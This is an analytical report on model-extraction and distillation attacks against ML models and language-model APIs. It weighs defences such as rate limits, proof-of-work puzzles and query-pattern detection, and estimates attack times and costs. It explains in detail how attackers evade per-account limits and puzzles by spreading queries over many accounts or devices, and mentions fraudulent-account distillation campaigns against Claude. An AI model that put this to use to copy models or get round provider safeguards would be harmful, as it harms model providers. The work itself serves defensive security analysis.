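Suppose an online retailer uses a language model to answer customers' questions. The model handles 50,000 conversations a day with six replies each, which comes to 300,000 requests a day, or 9 million in a 30-day month. Each request has 1,500 input tokens, mostly instructions and earlier messages, and each reply has 200 tokens.

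The average rate is 208 requests a minute. If the busiest minutes have five times that, the retailer needs about 1.8 million tokens a minute, which exceeds the limit of OpenAI's Build tier but is well below the next tier's limit of 4 million. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $45,000 a month before any discount for repeated text, with $27,000 for input and $18,000 for output.

In 17 days, the retailer sends 5.1 million requests, more than Zhipu's whole distillation campaign sent in the same time. Each Zhipu account averaged about a thousandth of the retailer's daily traffic. A provider that investigated its busiest accounts first would therefore reach the retailer long before the campaign's accounts.

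A provider could clear the retailer of suspicion by looking at the content of its requests, since nearly all of them are about orders and refunds. Content is less helpful for judging a publisher that wants topic labels for millions of archived articles. The publisher sends each article once, covers every subject and runs the work overnight in batches, as someone building a training set would.

### Making suspicious queries more expensive

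A provider can make querying harder for users whose queries reveal more about the model, instead of setting the same limit for everybody. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) do this with computing time in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. The user's computer has to solve a puzzle before the user can read an answer, and the puzzles get harder as the user's queries reveal more.

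To estimate what a query reveals, the provider splits its training data into separate parts and trains a small model, called a teacher, on each. The experiments used 250 teachers for handwritten digits and for house numbers, and 50 for CIFAR-10. Each teacher predicts a label for the query. The more the teachers agree, the less the answer depends on any particular training example, and the less it reveals about the data.

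The calculation comes from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what an answer reveals about any one training example. It imagines adding random noise to the vote counts and asks how likely the noise is to change the winner. The researchers express this as

½ × Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)

Here n* is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ is the number for another class i, σ is the size of the noise, and the sum covers all the other classes. The function erfc falls from 1 towards 0 as the gap between the counts grows.

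Suppose there are 250 teachers, σ = 10, and the vote is 240 for "3" and ten for "8". The noise would almost never change the result, so the query's privacy loss is small. If the vote is 130 to 120, the formula gives a 24% chance that the noise changes the result, and the privacy loss is large. The provider converts these probabilities into a privacy loss for each query and adds up the losses for each user. The user still receives the original model's answer, with no noise added.

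The provider then sets the difficulty of the next puzzle in four steps:

1. Use records of honest users to predict the total cost after the same number of queries.
2. Find the difference x between this prediction and the user's actual total.
3. Calculate a solving time of 1.0075^x.
4. Choose a puzzle that takes about that long.

The puzzle is a version of HashCash, a scheme designed to stop people from flooding a service. The server sends a string, and the user's computer looks for an ending that makes the string's hash start with k zero bits. A hash is a scrambled number of fixed length computed from the string. Finding the ending takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero bit doubles the work, while the server needs only one calculation to check the answer.

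The formula doubles the solving time for every 93 units of difference in either direction, so a user whose queries are unusually easy also gets harder puzzles.

### How much the puzzles slowed attackers and honest users

The next table shows the total time for each set of queries, with and without puzzles. The honest user sends images like those in the training set. The attacker with suitable images does the same and also trains on unlabelled images using a method called MixMatch. Other attackers send unrelated photographs or generate their own inputs.

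| Task | User | Queries | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Slowdown | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | honest | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 1.1 | – |
| digits | attacker, suitable images | 8,000 | 58.9 | 67.1 | 1.1 | 99.5% |
| digits | attacker, unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 289 | 98.7% |
| digits | attacker, generated inputs | 2 million | 14,375 | 276,904 | 19 | 95.2% |
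| house numbers | honest | 24,000 | 833 | 859 | 1.03 | – |
| house numbers | attacker, suitable images | 8,000 | 278 | 286 | 1.03 | 97.2% |
| house numbers | attacker, unrelated photographs | 24,000 | 833 | 33,413 | 40 | 92.5% |
| house numbers | attacker, generated inputs | 2 million | 68,355 | 330,769 | 5 | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | honest | 9,000 | 148 | 182 | 1.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | attacker, suitable images | 8,000 | 132 | 163 | 1.2 | 91.7% |
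| CIFAR-10 | attacker, unrelated photographs | 30,000 | 494 | 86,185 | 174 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | attacker, generated inputs | 20 million | 322,000 | 2.95 million | 9 | 87.2% |

The puzzles barely slow honest users, but attackers who query with unrelated photographs take 40 to 289 times as long. Attackers with suitable images, who make the most accurate copies with the fewest queries, are slowed no more than honest users.

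An attacker can tolerate even a 174-fold slowdown. It turns eight minutes into 24 hours on one machine, and the attacker can divide the puzzles among several machines.

The formula alone also can't explain the measured times. For digits, 10,000 unrelated photographs had a total privacy cost of 5,301, compared with 2,576 for an honest user. If the formula gives seconds, a single puzzle based on that difference of 2,725 would take about 22 years to solve, but all 10,000 queries took less than six hours. The program must have capped the difficulty somehow. A provider could raise the cap to slow attackers further, but an honest user with unusual images would then wait just as long.

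Dziedzic and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows in advance how hard each query's puzzle will be and sends only queries with easy puzzles. These tests based the difficulty on the most similar training images instead of the teachers' votes. On house numbers, this attacker sent 25,000 unrelated photographs in 254 seconds, slightly less than the 257 seconds an honest user took, and made a copy with 88.3% accuracy. On digits and CIFAR-10, the puzzles still made this attacker hundreds of times slower.

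Calculating the privacy cost also adds work for the provider, and made processing a group of 64 images take two to nine times as long. The method would be hard to apply to a large language model, because the provider would have to train dozens of teachers and the answers aren't votes for a fixed list of classes. The researchers didn't test it against attacks that recover exact weights. Label-only versions of those attacks might incur high privacy costs, since they send many inputs close to the decision boundary, where teachers are likely to disagree.

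Using several accounts weakens the scheme because the difficulty grows exponentially with each account's total. An excess cost of 930 on one account makes a puzzle about 1,000 times as long. If the attacker spreads the same queries over ten accounts, each has an excess of 93 and its puzzles are only twice as long. The researchers suggest setting the difficulty separately for each query, which would remove the benefit of splitting, but they leave this for later work.

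A provider could also charge money instead of requiring computing time, as Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot suggest in a summary of the research. The charge would be easy to add to existing bills and wouldn't waste electricity. But customers might object to prices that depend on a measure they can't check.

### Detecting attacks from patterns in the queries

PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019) measures the distances between a user's queries. It assumes that the distances between honest queries follow a bell curve, while an attacker who alters images to explore the decision boundary sends many images that are unusually close together. VarDetect (2021) is designed to detect users whose queries as a whole differ from the data the model is meant for.

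Weight-recovery attacks should be fairly easy to detect this way, because they send long series of nearly identical inputs. Distillation is much harder to detect. Dziedzic and colleagues note that PRADA fails against attackers who send only natural images. Later researchers built detectors for unrelated natural images, but they assumed that the defender already had examples of the attacker's data.

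An attacker whose inputs resemble honest users' queries may leave no pattern to detect. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) argue in *ModelGuard* that detection works only when attackers' queries are distributed differently from honest ones, which they consider a strong assumption. They also note that monitoring each user's query total fails when attackers divide their queries among several accounts. Their own defence changes the returned probabilities but keeps the winning class, so it does not protect against an attacker who needs only labels.

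### Query limits as a basic safeguard

Official advice nevertheless treats query limits as a basic precaution. *Model Extraction*, a guide from the research institute RAND, rates the attack's difficulty as low to moderate and describes it as relatively easy without safeguards such as access controls or query limits. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, recommends limiting both the total number of queries and their rate.

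This advice is sensible for a service with no rate limits, because even a loose limit stops a single account from sending unlimited queries and gives the provider a reason to count them. But in RAND's example, an attacker collects thousands of input-output pairs because there is no rate limit. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows 5,000 short requests a minute, so the usual limits don't prevent an attacker from collecting that many.

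The main objection is that limits apply to accounts, so one person can get around them by using many. OpenAI and Anthropic set limits for each organization and Google sets them for each project, and the campaigns described earlier used thousands of fraudulent accounts. Under Anthropic's published limits, 400 Start accounts have the same combined monthly spending cap as one Scale account, but together they could send up to 1.6 million requests a minute, compared with 13,000 for the Scale account. Lower limits for new accounts, waiting periods and identity checks make this harder by increasing the time, effort or money each account requires.

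One account can also serve many people. All the users of an app may reach the model through its developer's account, so the provider sees a single large customer. OpenAI advises developers to set daily, weekly or monthly limits for individual users and to block or review anyone who exceeds them. Developers have good reason to do this because they pay for every query an attacker sends through their app.

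## Attack times and costs under realistic limits

At 30 queries a second, recovering the 100,480 weights of a small network that returns raw scores takes a little over a day. At the same rate, recovering about 13,500 weights from a network that returns only labels takes more than five years. An attacker who split the queries across a thousand accounts or devices with the same weights would need two days instead of five years, so the number of accounts or devices an attacker can query often matters more than the rate limit on each one.

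### Times and prices for each type of attack

The table applies four limits to query counts from the earlier sections. One query a second is a slow limit for a device. Thirty a second is what a camera needs and equals the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image-labelling service allowed by default. Five thousand a minute is the request limit of OpenAI's lowest paid tier. A thousand a day is the tight quota suggested earlier for face unlocking. The price column assumes $1 per 1,000 queries, about what image-labelling services charged in 2025.

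| Attack | Queries | 1 a second | 30 a second | 5,000 a minute | 1,000 a day | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy of a house-number classifier, suitable images | 250 | 4 minutes | 8 seconds | 3 seconds | same day | $0.25 |
| copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, suitable images | 4,000 | 67 minutes | 2 minutes | 48 seconds | 4 days | $4 |
| shielded linear layer, 4,096 inputs | 4,097 | 68 minutes | 2 minutes | 49 seconds | 4 days | – |
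| 784-32-1, scores | 602,000 | 7 days | 5.6 hours | 2 hours | 1.6 years | $600 |
| 784-128-1, scores | 2.97 million | 34 days | 27 hours | 10 hours | 8 years | $3,000 |
| copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier, no images | 20 million | 231 days | 7.7 days | 2.8 days | 55 years | $20,000 |
| 25120-4-1, labels | 109 million | 3.5 years | 42 days | 15 days | 298 years | $109,000 |
| 784-10 with four layers of 16, labels | 5.3 billion | 169 years | 5.6 years | 2 years | 14,600 years | $5.3 million |
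| 784-10 with six layers of 16, labels | 106 billion | 3,350 years | 112 years | 40 years | 289,000 years | $106 million |
| 935,370 parameters, labels (extrapolation) | 1.1 trillion | 34,800 years | 1,160 years | 418 years | 3 million years | $1.1 billion |

The last row uses the earlier estimate of at least 2^40 queries, which was extrapolated from much smaller networks. Nobody has run that attack using only labels.

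At 30 queries a second, the 2^21.5 (about 3 million) queries for the 784-128-1 network take 27 hours. The four-layer label-only attack used 2^32.3 queries, which would take 5.6 years, and the six-layer attack used 2^36.6, which would take about 110 years. Adding one to the exponent doubles the time, so the difference of 4.3 between the last two exponents makes the six-layer attack take about 20 times as long.

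Researchers avoid these delays because they query models on their own machines. Carlini and colleagues extracted the 784-128-1 network in under an hour, which required more than 800 queries a second. The 2024 label-only attack by Chen and colleagues took several hours on a single processor core for a network with about 100,000 parameters, but its queries would take 42 days at 30 a second. The August 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues took 4.2 hours on the second layer of a network with 64 inputs, but its 1.8 billion queries would take 1.9 years at 30 a second.

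Some attacks on devices are so short that the rate hardly matters. The attack on a masked language model needed about 590,000 calls to the secure hardware. The model makes 64 such calls for every token, so at 20 tokens a second the attack would take less than eight minutes.

The prices are less certain than the times. The 2024 attack on OpenAI's ada and babbage models took about 39 million queries by the earlier estimate and cost less than $20, or about 50 cents per million queries. At that price, 5.3 billion queries would cost about $2,700 instead of $5.3 million. The comparison is rough because those were very short requests to cheap language models, but it shows that a large number of queries can cost little. Queries to a model running on a device cost only electricity.

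An attacker would also have little reason to extract the network in the $5.3 million row. It classifies handwritten digits from a public dataset, and anyone could train a better one for almost nothing. These attacks matter as evidence about larger networks, where the query counts are less certain.

The cost of querying a language model depends on the length of the exchanges. Alibaba's campaign sent over 151 million exchanges to Claude in about three months, an average of 19 a second. If each had 500 input tokens and a 1,000-token reply, they would cost $8.3 million at Claude Fable 5.1's price. Under the spending caps described earlier, sending that many in three months would take about 5,500 accounts in Anthropic's lowest published tier or 14 in its highest. The actual lengths, models and prices probably differed. But if 14 accounts could have been enough, the attackers probably used thousands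 to avoid attention or because top-tier accounts were hard to get.

### Steps that can run in parallel

The times above assume one account or device. Whether more of them help depends on how many queries have to wait for earlier answers.

An attacker training a copy on a fixed set of images can send every query at once. A data-free attack must send its queries in rounds, because the program that generates the inputs learns from the previous answers. With 1,000 queries per round, 20 million queries take 20,000 rounds. If each round takes a second, including the training step, the attack lasts at least 5.6 hours however many accounts the attacker has.

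The attack on numeric outputs searches many random lines for critical points, and these searches can run in parallel. Once the attacker has a critical point, the thousands of queries that measure it can also run in parallel. The attacker then has to wait before finding some of the signs, because the inputs for that test are computed from the recovered weights. Refining the weights adds another wait, and so does each deeper layer. The attack therefore has a modest number of stages, most of them with thousands of independent queries.

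The label-only attack by Ito and colleagues is even easier to split across machines. It starts the search for each intersection point from fresh random inputs, so 20,000 machines could each collect one point. The five rounds of searches for each point must run in sequence, because each round starts from the previous round's results.

Measuring the boundary's direction takes 783 searches, which can all run in parallel. Each search takes about 47 queries. A point takes about 265,000 queries in total, but only roughly 235, plus those for the walk along the boundary, have to run in sequence. If each answer arrives in half a second, the sequential part lasts a few minutes.

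The remaining queries are harder to divide among devices, because the attack recovers the layers in order. The attack on the four-layer digit network used about 140,000 of these queries for each of the first two layers, 351,000 for the third and 211,000 for the fourth. Even if the attacker had to send them all from one device at 30 a second, they would take less than eight hours. For the six-layer clothing network, they would take 7.7 days, two-thirds of it on the last hidden layer.

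These are worst cases, since checks on different neurons within a layer are independent and could run in parallel. Some searches must still run one after another. For example, when a weight is missing, the program tries up to 16 starting points in turn. Recovering the weights up to sign took little computing time by comparison, between 25 seconds and 66 minutes per network.

With k devices at r queries a second, the worst-case time is therefore

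T = Q_p / (r × k) + Q_s / r.

Here Q_p is the number of queries that can run in parallel and Q_s is the number that can't. For the four-layer digit network with 1,000 devices, the first term is 49 hours and the second is at most eight hours.

### A thousand accounts or devices

The next table gives the first term only, for 1,000 accounts or devices that use the same parameters.

| Queries | 1 a second each | 30 a second each | 5,000 a minute each | 1,000 a day each |
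|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.97 million | 49 minutes | 99 seconds | 36 seconds | 3 days |
| 20 million | 5.6 hours | 11 minutes | 4 minutes | 20 days |
| 5.3 billion | 62 days | 2 days | 18 hours | 15 years |
| 106 billion | 3.3 years | 41 days | 15 days | 289 years |
| 1.1 trillion (extrapolation) | 35 years | 1.2 years | 153 days | 3,000 years |

The shortest times are unrealistic. An attack on the 784-128-1 network wouldn't finish in 99 seconds, because the computation and the waits between stages would take longer than the queries.

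A thousand accounts is few compared with the distillation campaigns, one of which used more than 5,000 in ten days. Anthropic found one proxy network with 20,000 accounts. Even with a quota of 1,000 queries a day per account, a network of that size could make 5.3 billion queries in about nine months.

Extra accounts shorten an attack but don't make it cheaper, because the bill depends on the total number of queries. Spending caps can therefore slow a group of accounts much more than rate limits do. If each account can spend $500 a month at $1 per 1,000 queries, it can send 500,000 queries a month. A thousand accounts would then need almost 11 months to send 5.3 billion queries, compared with 18 hours under the rate limit alone.

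When the model runs on phones, the attacker pays for hardware instead of query fees. If a used phone costs $100, a thousand cost $100,000, and the attacker can resell them afterwards. The same queries would cost $5.3 million through an image-labelling service at list price.

Pooling works only if every device has the same parameters. A manufacturer could train a slightly different version for each group of devices, so an attacker who combined points from several versions would get inconsistent equations. Reordering the neurons or rescaling their weights wouldn't work, because neither changes the model's answers. The differences would have to move the critical points by more than the error the attack can tolerate.

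This defence is untested, and it would do little against distillation, because a copy can learn from several models that agree on nearly every photograph.

### How long the parameters stay the same

An attack that recovers exact weights also has to finish before the provider changes them. Suppose a company replaces a hosted model every six months. At 30 queries a second, one account could send the model 473 million queries in that time, which is enough for the numeric-output attacks in the table but less than a tenth of what the four-layer label-only attack needs. If a phone model stays in use for four years, it could answer 3.79 billion queries at the same rate, still 29% fewer than the label-only attack needs.

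Two phones could extract the weights in 2.8 years, but the stolen network might be out of date by then. Someone looking for spam that the current filter will miss needs the current model, while a competitor who wants to avoid training costs may still find an older model useful.

Small updates probably offer less protection than complete replacements. The differential attack can use further queries to double the number of correct digits in a partly accurate copy of a network. An attacker who had recovered the previous version could perhaps use a similar step to recover the weights after a minor update, though this hasn't been tested either. The old weights would be of little help if the new model were trained from scratch.

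Distillation is much less sensitive to timing. An attacker who needs 4,000 answers can collect them in a few minutes at 30 a second, or in four days under the tight quota. A provider would have to replace the model twice a week to interrupt the slower attack, and even then the answers already collected would still be good training data.

### The condition for infeasibility

A rate limit makes an attack infeasible if the attacker can't collect enough answers while the parameters stay the same:

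Q > r × k × L.

Q is the number of queries the attack needs, r is the rate allowed to each account or device, k is the number of accounts or devices, and L is how long the parameters remain in use. With a daily quota, r is the quota and L is in days. With a lifetime cap of C queries per account or device, the condition becomes Q > k × C, regardless of L.

The provider controls r and partly controls L, but has to guess k. It is often easier to calculate how many devices the attacker would need, which is Q / (r × L). Over four years, the four-layer label-only attack would need two always-on cameras at 30 frames a second, or five wake-word detectors. It would need about 1,330 keyboards limited to 2,750 predictions a day, or about 3,650 face-unlocking models limited to 1,000 a day. An attacker who wants the weights within one year would need four times as many devices.

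An attacker with too few queries to extract a whole network can still recover part of it. Ito and colleagues point out that an attacker with a budget of N queries is unlikely to recover a neuron that changes state on fewer than one input in N. In practice the threshold is higher, because finding each intersection point takes many queries. A camera's 3.79 billion queries would yield about 14,300 points for a network with 784 inputs. The attacker might then recover the more active neurons in the first few layers, but would probably miss neurons that account for fewer than about one in 14,300 intersection points.

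### Limits that honest users could tolerate

The same condition gives the largest daily limit that would stop each attack. The next table assumes four years (1,461 days) of use. Each limit applies per device and has to be slightly below the number shown.

| Attack | Limit against one device | Limit against 10 devices | Limit against 1,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy trained on 4,000 answers | 2.7 a day | 0.3 a day | 1 a year |
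| 784-32-1, scores | 412 a day | 41 a day | 0.4 a day |
| 784-128-1, scores | 2,030 a day | 203 a day | 2 a day |
| four layers of 16, labels | 3.6 million a day | 364,000 a day | 3,600 a day |
| six layers of 16, labels | 72 million a day | 7.2 million a day | 72,000 a day |
| 935,370 parameters, labels (extrapolation) | 753 million a day | 75 million a day | 753,000 a day |

No application in the earlier table could operate under the limits in the first row. The average phone owner unlocks the phone 100 times a day, and the third unlock would exceed the limit. Therefore, no daily limit on an ordinary application can stop an attacker who has suitable images.

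Only the least active applications could use a rate limit low enough to prevent weight recovery from scores. A limit of 203 queries per device per day would prevent recovery of the 784-128-1 network using ten devices. It would still allow the average 100 unlocks a day, but not the 275 daily predictions a keyboard needs for an average typist. Protecting against 1,000 devices would require a limit of two queries per device per day, which is too low for either application.

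When a model returns only labels, however, a limit of 3,600 queries a day per device would stop 1,000 devices from completing the four-layer attack. That limit would allow 36 times the average daily number of unlocks or 13 times the average daily number of keyboard predictions, but a camera would reach it after only two minutes of video.

A limit of 72,000 queries a day would stop the six-layer attack, but it would also cut off background effects after 80 minutes of video calls. If the extrapolation in the last row is right, the limit could be high enough for a camera to run at 30 frames a second for about seven hours a day, though a wake-word detector listening around the clock would still exceed it.

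An attacker with only ten devices is much easier to stop. The four-layer limit would then allow more than three hours of video a day, and the six-layer limit would allow continuous video at 60 frames a second. Keeping an attacker to ten devices helps a manufacturer as much as making the attack take 100 times as many queries.

The networks in this table are much smaller than the models phones use. Larger networks should take more queries to extract, so their label-only limits could be looser if nobody finds a better attack. Larger size doesn't justify a looser limit for distillation, in the first row, because the number of queries it needs depends mostly on the task and the attacker's data.

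### How far the counts could fall

A device sold today has to withstand attacks that researchers will publish over the next four years. Query counts have fallen sharply before. The differential attack needed 64 times fewer queries than its predecessor on one small network. If the four-layer label-only count also fell by a factor of 64, it would be 83 million, and a single camera could supply that many queries in 32 days.

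Distillation has also come to need fewer queries. Jagielski and colleagues compared ordinary training on a model's answers with a method that also learns from unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10, the second method reached 88.0% accuracy with 250 answers, while ordinary training reached only 86.5% with 4,000, sixteen times as many. The original model's accuracy was 95.8%.

Other improvements have been smaller or harder to compare. An earlier label-only attack used 2^32.3 queries to recover one convolutional layer of LeNet-5. The attack that Chen and colleagues published in August 2026 recovered both layers with 2^31.0 queries, 2.6 times fewer, but the two versions of LeNet-5 combined neighbouring outputs in different ways.

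Much of the recent progress has been in computing time, which a rate limit doesn't restrict. The sign-finding method of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, for example, mainly reduced computing time. The August 2026 method sorts 2,000 intersection points by neuron in about a minute, down from about 847 hours, using the same number of queries. As attacks need less computing time, rate limits provide more of a model's protection, because an attack that once needed months of processing now spends most of its time on queries.

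A provider can also accidentally reduce the number of queries an attack needs by returning more than a prediction. Some services explain their answers by showing how much each part of the input affected the result. This explanation is often the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use such explanations, reports that a copy of a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

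For exact recovery of a network with one hidden layer of h neurons, the survey gives a query count that grows as h × log h when the service returns gradients, under certain assumptions about the weights. When the service returns labels, the attack needs at least on the order of d × h queries, where d is the number of inputs. For 784 inputs and 128 neurons, ignoring the unknown constants, that is about 620 queries with gradients and 100,000 with labels. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries a day could then finish the gradient attack within a day.

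The label-only experiments support the same conclusion. With access to the gradients of the 935,370-parameter network, Chen and colleagues collected 100,000 intersection points using 7.2 million queries, or about 72 per point. By the earlier extrapolation, finding one point in that network from labels alone takes about a million queries.

Some explanations instead give a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would change the answer. Suppose a linear classifier rejects a loan application and returns the nearest acceptable one, measured by straight-line distance. The line between the two applications is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it gives the direction of the weights. The acceptable application lies on the boundary, which gives the bias. No practical quota could prevent this attack, because one exact counterfactual is enough to recover the whole classifier up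 to a scale factor.

### The information floor

Whatever attack researchers invent, it can't extract more information than the answers contain. Suppose a network has P parameters and the attacker wants b bits of each. There are 2^(P × b) possible settings. If each answer has one of K values, N queries can produce at most K^N different sequences of answers, even when the attacker chooses each query after seeing the previous answer. To tell all the settings apart, the attacker needs K^N to be at least 2^(P × b), which gives

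N ≥ P × b / log₂ K.

The four-layer digit network has 13,546 parameters, including the biases. At 20 bits per parameter, about the precision that the differential attack achieves before refinement, the attacker needs 270,920 bits. Each query returns one of ten labels, which carries at most 3.32 bits, so the attacker needs at least about 82,000 queries. The actual attack used 5.3 billion, or 65,000 times as many.

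This slightly overstates the minimum because some settings give the same labels. For this network, the harmless changes described earlier account for about 1,800 of the 270,920 bits, which lowers the minimum by less than 1%.

The next table uses 20 bits per parameter throughout and treats a score as a 64-bit number.

| Network | Answer | Information floor | Queries used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
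| 784-32-1 | one score | 7,900 | 602,000 | 77 |
| 784-128-1 | one score | 31,000 | 2.97 million | 94 |
| 784-10 with four layers of 16 | label | 82,000 | 5.3 billion | 65,000 |
| 784-10 with six layers of 16 | label | 85,000 | 106 billion | 1.2 million |
| 935,370 parameters | label | 5.6 million | 1.1 trillion (extrapolation) | 200,000 |

The minimum number of queries needed barely changes between four and six layers, while the number actually used rises twentyfold. Most of the increase therefore comes from the difficulty of finding useful points in a deeper network.

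At 30 queries a second, 82,000 labels take 45 minutes and 5.6 million take about two days. A camera's rate limit therefore gives no permanent guarantee, even for the largest network in the table, but a tight daily quota can. Determining all 935,370 parameters to 20 bits requires 5.6 million labels. At 1,000 labels a day, one device supplies 1.46 million in four years, so three devices together would fall short, though four would be enough in principle.

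Biswas and colleagues warn that the number of bits in a label isn't by itself a lower bound on the queries needed for parameter recovery. The calculation gives a lower bound only if the attacker doesn't know in advance which parameter values are likely and wants every parameter to the stated precision. Many trained models start from a public one, so the attacker already knows much of the answer. Eight bits per parameter might also be enough, which would reduce the 5.6 million to 2.3 million. Side channels such as timing and power consumption add information that the formula leaves out.

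The floor also does not apply to distillation. Jagielski and colleagues copied an image classifier with 193 million parameters by training on its answers to 1.3 million photographs. In one version, the attacker saw only the five most likely classes and their probabilities, which carry at most about 370 bits per answer. Determining every parameter to 20 bits from such answers would take at least 10 million queries. The attacker's copy used about an eighth as many and reached 95.9% agreement with the original by a looser measure that considers each model's top five classes.

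A floor based on the size of the answer can also be much too low, because some of the numbers in an answer may be redundant. When one neuron switches in a network with 784 inputs and ten scores, 7,840 slopes change, one for each pair of input and score. Because of the repeated pattern that Abad and colleagues describe, only 793 of those changes are independent, or about a tenth.

### Hardness results for networks that an attacker can query

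A proof that extraction is hard would be better than an estimate based on the best known attack. Several such proofs exist, but none gives a useful minimum for the networks in the tables.

The most direct result, by Jagielski and colleagues, concerns networks that return zero on almost every input. In the earlier example, finding the exceptions takes up to 4.3 billion queries, or 4.5 years at 30 queries a second, and three more hidden neurons could raise that to about 1,160 years. But this only protects a model from an attacker who wants a copy that matches it on every input.

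The same researchers show that deciding whether two networks always give the same output is NP-hard, even with full access to both sets of weights, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. An attacker has to test the copy on a sample of inputs. If it agrees with the original on 100,000 random inputs, as one of the label-only copies did, the true disagreement rate is probably below about three in 100,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million matching answers. At 30 queries a second, that takes 28 hours, as long as extracting the 784-128-1 network from its scores.

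A third result, cited by Jagielski and colleagues, is a proof that the number of samples needed to learn a deep network with random weights grows exponentially with depth, for any method that uses only noisy averages over the data. Ordinary neural-network training is such a method, so the proof limits distillation. But trained networks are much easier to copy than random ones, as the 4,000-query attacks show. The proof also doesn't cover the differential attack, which relies on exact answers at carefully chosen inputs.

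Cryptography gives stronger results. A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If a neural network computed such a function and an attacker could learn the network efficiently by querying it, the attacker could predict its outputs on new inputs. Random outputs can't be predicted, so this would distinguish the function from a random one, which cryptographers believe can't be done efficiently.

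*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) applies this argument to ReLU networks. If a network with L hidden layers can compute a pseudorandom function on strings of zeros and ones, then no efficient method can learn every network with L + 2 hidden layers, even if it chooses its own queries. The two extra layers handle queries that contain other numbers. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the result covers ReLU networks of depth six.

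An older result concerns circuits of majority gates, which resemble simple neurons and return 1 when more than half their inputs are 1. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), five layers of these gates are enough to make efficient learning impossible if factoring certain large numbers is hard. This holds even if the learner only has to be right on most random inputs, so the result also rules out approximate copies, unlike the result about rare exceptions.

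These proofs concern the computing time an attack needs, so a rate limit adds little to them. If a network hides a 256-bit key and returns one bit per query, a few hundred answers are usually enough to rule out every wrong key, but the attacker has no practical way to search through 2^256 keys. Such a network would be safe without a rate limit, but companies train networks to recognise photographs, and nothing in that training makes them behave like ciphers. The proofs also describe what happens as networks grow, and don't give the number of queries or hours needed to attack a particular network.

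There is less theory about how many queries ordinary models need. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) notes that for many types of model, nobody has worked out bounds on the number of queries needed for complete extraction. For the four-layer digit network, known figures range from about 82,000 labels to 5.3 billion, which would take between 45 minutes and 5.6 years to collect at 30 queries a second.
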